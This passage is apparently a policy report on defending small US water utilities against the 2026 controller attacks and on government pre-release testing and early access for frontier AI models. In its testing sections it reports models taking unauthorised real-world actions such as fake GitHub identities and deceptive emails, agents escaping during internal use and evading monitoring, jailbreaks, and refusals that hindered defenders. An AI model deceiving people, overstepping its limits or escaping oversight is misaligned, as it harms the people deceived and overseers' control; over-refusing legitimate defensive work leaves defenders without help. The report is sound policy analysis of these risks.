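Old equipment makes small water utilities harder to defend. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves, for example by starting a pump when the level in a tank falls. Utilities often keep them for decades. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025) explains that ageing control systems don't work with modern security protocols, and that small utilities often can't afford to upgrade them. Staff also have to divide their attention between security and regulatory duties.

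A patch can also stop the service it is meant to protect. In mid-November 2026, outages hit major banks, technology companies and airlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI scanners had found, and said that some upgraded systems were "not coming back as expected" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Banks and airlines have engineers on call and spare systems for testing, but a clinic that can't open its patient records may have to send people home. A school district can save risky updates for the summer holiday, but a water utility has to install them while it is operating.

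### The attacks on water systems in 2026

Federal agencies warned water utilities three times in the months before the attacks of late July. In a March alert, *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told utilities to limit their controllers' exposure to the internet and replace default passwords. On 7 April seven agencies issued an advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), warning that hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers since at least March. They updated the advisory on 22 July.

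The new wave began five days later. Attackers reached controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and others had flooding. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that several utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation.

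A single coordinated intrusion in Minnesota knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed systems in the sector during July, most often through a controller connected to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) called this the first federal count. Staff at the plants isolated the affected equipment and prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

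The agencies attribute the campaign that began in the spring to a group affiliated with Iran. Officials also suspect Iran of the July wave, but the FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their alert. The spring campaign was in some ways more dangerous because the attackers copied the programs that controllers run and altered some of them, disabling alarms and automatic shutdowns so that equipment could become unsafe without anyone knowing. A security executive told SC Media that in 2023, by contrast, an Iranian group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, mostly by changing default passwords and displaying political messages.

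The attacks are better evidence of how exposed small utilities are than of what AI can do, because little is publicly known about whether the attackers used it. *‘This is an Active Threat’* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, says in its headline that the government warned of "AI help", but it is too weak a source to settle the matter. The two federal alerts of 30 July don't mention AI. The attackers didn't need AI to change the settings of an unprotected controller, though it could have helped them find targets or rewrite the controllers' programs.

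The attackers in the July wave found controllers that were open to the internet and had weak passwords or none, so faster patching would not have stopped them. The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by outside contractors, which means one installer's bad habit can expose dozens of towns. CISA (2026) added that some cellular modems that contractors install for remote access appear in no inventory, so a conscientious manager could have read all three warnings and wrongly concluded that her utility had nothing on the internet.

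### Grants to states and towns

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the main federal fund for local cyber defence. Congress created it in 2021 and authorised $1 billion over four years. States apply with a security plan, and at least 80% of the money must go to local governments, with a set share for rural areas, according to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025). A town can use the money to hire a contractor, replace equipment or introduce a second proof of identity at login. A private clinic can't count on the programme because it isn't a local government.

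The money moved slowly. By August 2024, nearly two years after the programme opened, it had provided $172 million for 839 projects, an average of about $205,000 each, although Congress had authorised $600 million for the first two years. StateScoop reports that some officials blamed inexperienced grant staff and turnover, and that the contribution required of recipients rises every year. *These federal grants could help shore up your cyberdefences* (Murakami, 2023) describes an earlier review in which GAO warned that smaller governments often have nobody who knows how to write a grant application. The governments that most need the money are therefore among the least likely to apply.

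There is also little evidence on how much the grants improved security. GAO counted projects and checked that the agencies had followed the rules, but didn't measure whether attacks had become rarer or less harmful. GovTech reports that, according to state officials, tools paid for by the programme interrupted an attack on a local airport and another on a county's emergency call centre in Utah. These accounts are plausible, but the officials want the programme renewed, and nobody knows how many funded tools missed an attack.

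The programme's authority lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026 but added no money for new grants (StateTech, *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants*, 2025). A spending package that January would have extended the authority to 30 September (CyberScoop). Towns can still spend earlier awards, because each year's money is available for four years, but a town that discovered its exposed controllers in July had no new round of grants to apply for.

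The House has passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the programme through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*). In June a coalition of state and local associations asked for $300 million for a single year, more than the original average of $250 million a year. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reported that officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November.

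Their chances should improve in January. Maggie Hassan, who is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced a one-year renewal in 2025 with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi Democrat who expects to lead the House committee, promises to extend the programme and do more for water utilities (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Congress would also need to fund the programme, which it failed to do when it passed the November 2025 renewal.

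Congress should renew the grants, but let a state spend a town's share on services for the town without requiring a separate application. It should also pay for a simple evaluation. When there isn't enough money for every eligible town, a state could choose among similar applicants by lottery, then compare the number of exposed devices and successful intrusions in the chosen and unchosen towns two years later.

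### Free scans and shared warnings

CISA offers free vulnerability scanning. A water utility, for example, gives CISA its internet addresses, and CISA regularly checks them from outside for known flaws and exposed equipment, then sends the utility a report. The scans don't interfere with its pumps. CISA's regional advisers can explain the results, and EPA offers separate technical help to water systems.

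The July attacks exposed a gap in this service. A utility can't list a modem it doesn't know about, and the modem's address usually belongs to a telephone company. CISA could instead search the whole US internet for water controllers. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable device in critical infrastructure. It should use that power routinely for controllers on cellular networks, then phone the owner, because an email to an overworked operator may go unread for weeks. If the utility agrees, the telephone company could also block connections from unknown addresses without sending anyone to the pumping station.

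While it had federal funding, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which now charges for membership, passed on warnings and, according to Quinlan, gave free tools and monitoring to 18,000 state and local bodies, including schools, public hospitals and utilities. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the federal funding and wrote to every governor asking for support (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). A link in Quinlan's article gives the amount as $50 million a year, or about $2,800 for each former member.

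Restoring the centre would be good value if the money paid for monitoring. An analyst who notices at 3 a.m. that a school's server is contacting a known criminal address helps a small member far more than another bulletin would. Many states could pay for the service themselves, and the bill's critics can fairly ask why they shouldn't, since it mainly benefits them. But detecting an attack in one state can also protect the other 49, and no state has much reason to pay for that benefit.

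### Coaches, students and volunteers

The Cyber Readiness Institute's programme is the best available test of whether small utilities will accept free help. Its course covers passwords, updates, suspicious emails and safe file storage, and is meant to take about six weeks. The institute hoped to enrol up to 200 utilities over two years. It drew interest from 113, of which 72 started and 43 finished. Most took much longer than six weeks because they were short of staff.

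The institute concludes that coaches made utilities far more likely to finish. It reports completion rates of 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without one, but these can't be completion rates. Sixty utilities started with a coach, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, while only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages match the shares of those 43 that had a coach (33) and didn't (10). If that is how they were calculated, 55% of the coached utilities finished (33 of 60), compared with 83% of the others (10 of 12). Coaches probably didn't do any harm, since utilities that declined one may have been more capable from the start. But the programme provides no evidence that coaching raised completion.

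When the institute asked participants in the course why they might not act on what they had learned, 26 cited a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and only 13 a lack of guidance. More training won't solve the first two problems. How utilities heard about the course also seemed to affect whether they finished it. More than half of those that came through a water association did, compared with a third of the rest. The institute also made over 1,000 telephone calls, which brought in only a handful of utilities. New York gives wastewater operators who take the course four hours' credit towards renewing their licences, a cheap incentive that other states could copy.

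The most promising model for hands-on help is the "circuit rider", a technician who travels between small rural water systems and helps with repairs. Operators are more likely to accept cybersecurity help from someone they already trust to fix their equipment. A House bill would add cybersecurity to the Agriculture Department's circuit rider programme for systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, and Nicole Tisdale recommended something similar in testimony to Congress.

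At university cybersecurity clinics, supervised students assess a local organisation and write it a security plan. Volunteer groups and some states' civilian reserves send experienced people to help, sometimes after an attack. Both are cheap, and the clinics train people who may later work in local government. But students leave at the end of term, and volunteers have other jobs. Neither group should change the settings of a live water controller without an engineer present. There seems to be no good study of how much either reduces successful attacks, so federal support should start small and include such a study.

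### Sharing a security team

Several small organisations can share a security team that none of them could afford alone. The team might belong to a state, a group of counties or a private company, and it collects alerts from every member's network. Texas runs a service like this, and the Texas Water Development Board's *TWDB Cybersecurity Resources* recommends it to local bodies.

An employer needs at least five people to keep one analyst on duty at all hours, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year. A utility serving 2,000 people can't pay that, but 300 utilities could share the cost for $2,500 each. If one team could watch 300 small networks, teams for 50,000 water systems would cost about $125 million a year. That excludes sensors and repairs, and larger utilities would need more attention.

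An intruder who breaks into the shared team's systems gets access to every member. A technology executive made a similar point to SC Media about companies that maintain equipment inside hundreds of utilities. The shared team should therefore be able to see alerts from pumps and valves but not control the equipment. When the team needs to make a change, the local operator should open a temporary connection and close it afterwards. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* advises utilities to contact their installers and suppliers, because a weakness at one customer may exist at many others.

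### Two AI pilots

On 21 September 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act with sponsors from both parties. The bill would have CISA buy access to frontier models and help operators use them to find and fix weaknesses. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) distinguishes the bill from the administration's pilot, Project Watershed 250.

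| | AI Cyber Defense Act | Project Watershed 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in the House | Announced on 31 August 2026 |
| Run by | CISA | National Cyber Director's office and Texas Cyber Command |
| Open to | Critical infrastructure operators, with priority for small, rural, public and nonprofit ones | Texas water and wastewater utilities |
| Help | AI models and technical assistance | Security assessments, help with repairs and new defensive tools |
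| Money | $100 million, if Congress appropriates it | Companies volunteer their services; no significant budget |
| Duration | 2027 to 2031 | Six months |

The bill's $100 million would provide about $2,000 per system, or $400 a year, if it were divided equally among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. CISA expects an average organisation to spend about $400 a year on complying with its incident-reporting rule. The real share would be smaller because hospitals, power companies and other operators could also apply. The 50,000 systems include about 450 large ones, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* gives a total of 152,000, but that figure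 includes places such as campsites and factories with their own supply.

CISA would therefore have to help only some utilities or provide help centrally. If it chose 1,000 utilities, each could receive $100,000 of help over five years, but 49,000 would get nothing. It could instead hire 100 travelling specialists at $200,000 a year each, but that would use the whole budget and leave no money for AI. Each specialist would cover 450 of the 45,000 small systems and could spend about two and a half working days on each over five years. That is enough time to find a forgotten modem, set passwords and save a clean copy of the controller's program.

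Gottheimer argues that AI can help "a small town's IT guy find and patch a gap", but many small towns have no IT person. The utility doesn't own the source code of its controllers, so it can't use AI to search that code for flaws and write patches as a software company can. It could use AI to list the devices on its network, explain a firewall's settings in plain language and compare each controller's program with a clean copy. The FBI and EPA recommend that comparison, which could reveal the kind of tampering seen in the spring campaign. A specialist with a good AI tool might do in a morning what used to take two days, so the bill should pay for specialists who bring these tools with them.

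Project Watershed 250 comes closer to this. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, which specialises in industrial equipment. In *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, Texas Cyber Command promises hands-on repairs as well as assessments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants to find "a specific, concrete solution" and expand from there. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he described the pilot as the start of a national programme. Cybersecurity Dive gives the pilot's length as 60 days, but Axios and CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* say six months.

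Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, too many for volunteers to repair in six months. A pilot can cover fewer, but its organisers should define success in advance. They could scan every participating utility before the work and again six months after it ends, and publish how many controllers were still exposed. They should also record the hours that companies donated. If each repair took 40 hours of a specialist's unpaid time, donated labour alone won't be enough to extend the programme to 50,000 systems.

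Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, want a larger effort. In a 17 November letter to Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, they asked for defensive tools that "continuously identify vulnerabilities, develop and test fixes" and block attacks, with CISA leading their adoption by banks, hospitals, utilities and agencies. They also proposed security standards for AI agents and a "national cyber defense grand challenge" to shorten the time between the discovery of a serious flaw and effective protection. Clayton had not commented when Greig and Smalley reported on the letter the next day.

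The senators acknowledge that patches can disrupt essential services, and November's outages suggest that automatic repair would be reckless at a water plant. An AI agent that restarts a pump controller at the wrong moment could cause the same loss of pressure as the July attackers did. AI should prepare the change, and a person should approve it, make it at a quiet hour and be ready to work the pumps by hand. The senators' proposed challenge could include a shared laboratory with the most common controllers, so that one careful test serves hundreds of utilities. The challenge should score entries on how often their repairs break something as well as on speed.

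### Money, services or rules

Cash suits a large city that has its own engineers and knows what it needs. A small town usually gets more from a service, because someone else does the buying and the work. But users can come to depend on a free service, as members of the state and local centre found when its funding ended. Texas utilities may have the same problem when the companies' free period ends. Any federal service should have funding for several years and leave the utility with copies of its own settings and records. The provider should also tell the utility at the start what will happen when the funding ends.

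Federal help may also encourage a town council to spend its own money on something more visible than security. Requiring towns to match a grant makes this less likely, but it excludes those that can't afford the match. It would be fairer to ask for a few free or cheap steps in return, such as naming a person responsible for security and letting CISA scan the utility's network. When a council neglects security, its residents suffer, and they can't choose another water company.

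Minimum standards would reach utilities that don't join voluntary programs. In 2023, EPA tried to introduce some through a memo reinterpreting existing rules, but withdrew it after industry opposition and legal challenges. Kramer and colleagues write that EPA still lacks clear authority to impose broad requirements. It can make utilities assess their risks, keep emergency plans and fix critical flaws in an emergency, but many of the 45,000 smallest fall outside its powers. Kramer and colleagues also say that about 80% of water systems lack basic protections, but that figure comes from a senator's press release and should be treated with some caution.

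A bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff, both Democrats, would set tiered standards and devote $600 million a year to water cybersecurity. That is $12,000 per community system, 30 times the annual share under Gottheimer's bill. The standards could reasonably require large utilities to monitor their networks around the clock and test their defences. For the smallest utilities, three rules would cover most of what went wrong in July: no controller directly reachable from the internet, a unique password on every device, and a yearly rehearsal of running the plant by hand. An inspector can check the first remotely. A long list of required policies and forms would take up operators' time without making their equipment safer.

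The case for some federal minimum is strong because the attackers crossed state lines easily and contractors install the same equipment in several states. Opponents say that water is a local service and that Washington doesn't understand small systems. The 2023 memo also shows the risk of an agency stretching an old law. Congress should therefore grant the authority explicitly and let states enforce equivalent rules of their own, as most already do for drinking-water quality. An industry body could draft the technical details for EPA's approval, similar to the arrangement for the electricity grid.

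Security rules for small utilities would mostly lead to fines, paid by ratepayers, unless the utilities also get help. Each small utility should get a free visit to help it comply, and a year to do so before any penalty applies. If Congress won't fund the visits, it should limit the mandatory measures to what an operator can do alone in a day.

### Making suppliers responsible

The alternative is for manufacturers to build in protection, rather than leaving 50,000 operators to secure equipment that somebody else designed and installed. In July the attackers turned on password protection on some controllers where it had been off. A manufacturer could ship controllers that refuse every remote change until the owner sets a password. The manufacturer would have to do some design work and answer a few more help-desk calls, but the change would protect every buyer, including those who never read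 a federal alert.

CISA has encouraged companies since 2023 to make products "secure by design", and many have signed a voluntary pledge. The pledge has no penalties, and a customer can't easily tell which companies keep it. The government could go further by buying only controllers that come with safe default settings and free security updates for a stated number of years. It could attach the same condition to the federal loans and grants that pay for much of the country's water equipment. Manufacturers would be unlikely to make a separate, less safe version for other buyers.

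Liability would put more pressure on software suppliers. Software licences usually exclude nearly all responsibility for damage, and a small town can't negotiate a different contract with a multinational supplier. Congress could forbid such exclusions when a supplier ignores basic precautions, for example by shipping every device with the same password or leaving a known serious flaw unrepaired. A supplier that followed a recognised standard would have a defence. This is fairer than making suppliers pay for every flaw, because AI now finds flaws in even the most careful companies' work. Volunteers who give away open-source code should be exempt, and a company that sells a product containing that code should be liable for the whole product.

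Suppliers reply that customers misuse good equipment. They have a point about July, since a manufacturer can't stop a contractor from connecting its controller to an open modem against instructions. Contractors should therefore be responsible for their own installations. A utility's contract could require the installer to give it a list of every remote connection and pay for repairs if the installer left one unprotected. Small contractors might need insurance, and some would raise their prices or leave the business, which would hurt remote towns with only one contractor. States could reduce these effects by providing a standard contract and a tested network design that any contractor can copy.

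Better products will take years to replace the old ones. A controller that a town bought in 2012 may still be running its pumps in 2035, and liability rules for new equipment won't make it safer. The cheapest useful measure for that town is to have a technician visit and disconnect the controller from the internet.

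## Testing models before release and giving defenders early access

The government can try to get powerful new models to defenders before attackers have them. If software makers can use a model for a few weeks before its public release, they can fix some of the flaws it finds in their software before criminals can use it to look for them. Officials can use test results to identify which models are dangerous enough to justify delaying public release. Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to volunteer for both testing and early access.

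### The process in the order

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. A model that passes a secret threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

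A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get early access so they can help protect critical infrastructure. Every step is optional, and the section expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

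The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often suggest. It sets no minimum time between the two releases, though most of the patching would have to happen in that interval. Suppose the government gets a model on 1 March and the partners get it on 31 March. A partner finds a serious flaw on 10 April, the software's maker releases a patch two weeks later, and a hospital takes the median 43 days to install it, finishing on 6 June. If the developer released the model to everyone on 1 May, the hospital would remain exposed to the flaw for about five more weeks, even though a patch was available.

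President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, calls the version he signed on 2 June "scaled-back". But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the draft that Trump postponed. Any large cuts were therefore probably made before 21 May.

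### An unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The framework is not classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes an official as saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also sent staff to a White House meeting on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

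Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that the arrangement doesn't clearly define either term. Developers are supposed to submit a version close to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it in a secure environment that logs access in detail.

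Reviewing only near-final versions of state-of-the-art models leaves two gaps. "State of the art" is a relative standard, so a model that would have alarmed officials in 2026 could escape review in 2027 because better ones exist. Limiting review to near-final versions also misses models that a developer uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model on them and some may describe unpatched flaws. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company can object. Even who counts as a trusted partner is unclear, and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit in September over the lack of disclosure in *Federal agencies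 sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it remained unpublished in mid-October.

The administration has published a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The accord is a voluntary promise about the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It may improve how the companies run their own tests, but it doesn't specify when a hospital can use a new model.

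### The releases that officials delayed

The government had changed several releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026), which five Democratic senators signed, says officials cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

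Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after talks with the administration, and launched it on 9 July. Google also gave the government early access to a security model that month. No public account describes the August framework changing a release.

Commerce relied on export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The clause against licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" out of public view. He has a point, because a developer that has seen a rival's product become unavailable for 18 days may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

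The five senators want Congress to write the process into law. In the meantime, they asked the administration how a company would learn of a restriction, present its own evidence and appeal, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability. That last distinction matters because a jailbreak may need only a fix to the safeguards, while a dangerous ability may justify holding back the model until defenders have prepared.

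### What a cyber score measures

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles with one right answer, such as finding a password hidden in a program. Harder tests require a working exploit. The most realistic tests use a cyber range, an imitation network that the model must take over step by step. The UK AI Security Institute used a cyber range for its 32-step test, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts.

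Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If it succeeds in three of ten test attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a modest rate can be dangerous if attackers can easily retry. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Nobody was defending the simulated network, which could matter more than the size of the sample. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% overall success rate would mean about 96% success at each step. Defenders who reduced that to 90% would cut the overall rate to about 3% (0.9³²). Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how defences that make each step slightly harder can greatly reduce a model's overall success rate.

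A test score also can't predict how many people will suffer attacks, because that depends on who has the model and what they want. Mosk found that attackers exploited about as many flaws after Mythos Preview's launch as before, but only selected organisations had that model, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen after an open release.

Testing can also cause harm. In July the same UK institute gave models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute says the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the totals do not reliably rank the two models. The incidents show that a government laboratory needs containment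 at least as good as a developer's.

CAISI has the main US testing agreements outside the classified process. In May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the agreements cover models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because they can't tell from a refusal what the model could do without its safeguards. But in June the White House restricted CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

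Any threshold will also need frequent revision. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent models' cyber abilities follow a long-term trend rather than a sudden jump. If so, officials can plan for them. They could set a fixed level of ability that triggers review, so that a weaker developer doesn't escape review merely because a stronger one has moved ahead. They could also publish a date each year for reconsidering that level.

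### Fuller access for verified defenders

Safeguards can block defenders as well as criminals, since a request to analyse malware may look like a request to write it. The five senators say Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model during the July breach because US models' refusals hindered its investigation.

In a verified-user programme, the developer checks a customer's identity and work, then gives them a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026), while Anthropic picked organisations for Project Glasswing. In May, 35 House members from both parties asked the National Cyber Director to "expand controlled defensive access" through a voluntary framework (MLex, *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats*, 2026).

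Suppose 10,000 people apply for early access and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 95% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants would admit five criminals and turn away 990 defenders. A stricter check would admit fewer criminals but turn away more defenders, probably including many freelancers and people at small organisations with little paperwork. Developers therefore can't rely on screening applicants alone. They should also limit customers to networks they have permission to test, keep logs and watch for stolen accounts. Requiring written permission from each target would have made it harder for spies to misuse Claude as they did in 2025.

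A town's only water operator is unlikely to apply for early access. CISA could vouch for the security firms and shared teams that work for small utilities, so that one approval would cover hundreds of utilities. That would help CISA widen access for small operators, as section 2 of the order directs.

Officials also have their own interests in who gets early access. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. The White House cited national security, and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The security concern was legitimate, but the concern about computing power put the government in competition with other defenders for the same machines. Early access can also help a security company win customers from competitors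 that lack it. The government should publish its criteria for choosing partners, reserve places for organisations that serve small operators, and list the partners once the model is public.

### Voluntary tests, compulsory tests or licences

Proposals to go beyond the order differ mainly in what happens if a test goes badly.

| Option | Example | Government's power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Executive Order 14409 | None under the order |
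| Compulsory access | Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act | Can test the model and offer guidance |
| Compulsory evaluation with a deadline | A federal framework proposed by June 2026 | Can test, but the developer may release if CAISI is late |
| Private audits | A bipartisan bill from June 2026 | Can fine the developer $1 million per violation |
| Emergency suspension | FRONTIER Act | Can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
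| Licensing | An approach like the Food and Drug Administration's | Can forbid release until it approves |

Voluntary testing is quick to set up and easy to change. Companies have reason to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and can find problems they missed. But a developer in a hurry can decline the test, and developers whose models most need testing may be the most likely to decline.

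Warner's bill would close that gap. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to give the government access to covered models, but would not need its approval to release them or have to fix the problems it found. The NSA's director would send developers guidance. Access would give defenders warning and officials independent knowledge of the models, and a developer that ignored a serious finding would struggle to claim later that it had taken reasonable care.

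A deadline protects developers from endless reviews, but it also means the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns. If five developers each released four covered models a year and each review took 30 days, the reviews would take 600 days in total, so CAISI would need at least two full teams to complete them within the year. Under the June bill, private auditors licensed by CAISI would share the work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the audits and to the sharing of companies' data.

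Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups told senators in September that the government, not companies, should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent (ARI (2026)). Senior officials considered a licensing system like the one for medicines, according to LawAI. Licensing is the only option in the table that reliably stops a dangerous model before anyone uses it. This would be very valuable if a model could do severe damage faster than defenders could patch their systems.

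The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, while developers update models every few months. Clinical trials also measure a drug's effect on patients directly, but no test yet links a model's cyber score to a number of victims. A licensing office would often have to guess, and it would have more reason to fear blame for a bad approval than for a delay. Delays would also keep models from people trying to use them to fix software.

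Congress should require developers to provide pre-release access to models above a fixed threshold, with a 30-day limit on each review. It should also create a narrow emergency power to stop a release. Officials who use that power should have to give written reasons and allow a quick appeal. The review should start before a developer runs large numbers of agents on the model internally, since OpenAI's agents escaped at that stage. Lawmakers could attach these conditions to the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act outline.

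### The senators' call for independent testers

Mandatory testing would be of limited use if developers chose the testers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers control who sees unreleased models. He said nondisclosure agreements limit what testers can say, although testers can publish some findings about catastrophic risks. He added that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

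Johnson reported on a letter that Senators Cantwell and Rounds sent on 13 October, a month before their letter on defensive tools. The senators asked the administration for measurable safety standards, including rules for keeping agents inside test environments. They also want CAISI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to test models for cyber and biological dangers and for attempts to escape. Universities and qualified private testers would do some of this testing. The NSA and federal research agencies would help develop standards and test sites for defensive AI.

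The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes the senators as writing that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents". That total includes evading monitoring and "other unexpected actions", so it is not a count of break-ins. The case for outside testers doesn't depend on the total, because OpenAI missed or dismissed its own warnings for weeks, and a tester who doesn't rely on the company for access has less reason to do the same.

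The national laboratories are a good choice for testing models because they already handle classified information and have powerful computers. They should share the work with the NSA, which knows how real attackers operate but may want to use the flaws a model finds. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it. CAISI could publish an unclassified summary of each review, giving the kind of task, the number of attempts and whether anyone was defending the target, while the NSA kept the details of the attacks secret.

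More testers would mean more places from which a model could leak. A thief who copied its weights could run it without safeguards, and recent intrusions at the FBI and Treasury show that federal systems can't be assumed to be secure. The order requires only "access", so testers could usually work on the developer's own servers through a monitored connection. Copies should leave the company only for classified tests that can't run there, and they should run only on machines with no route to the internet.

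### Rivals that face no such rule

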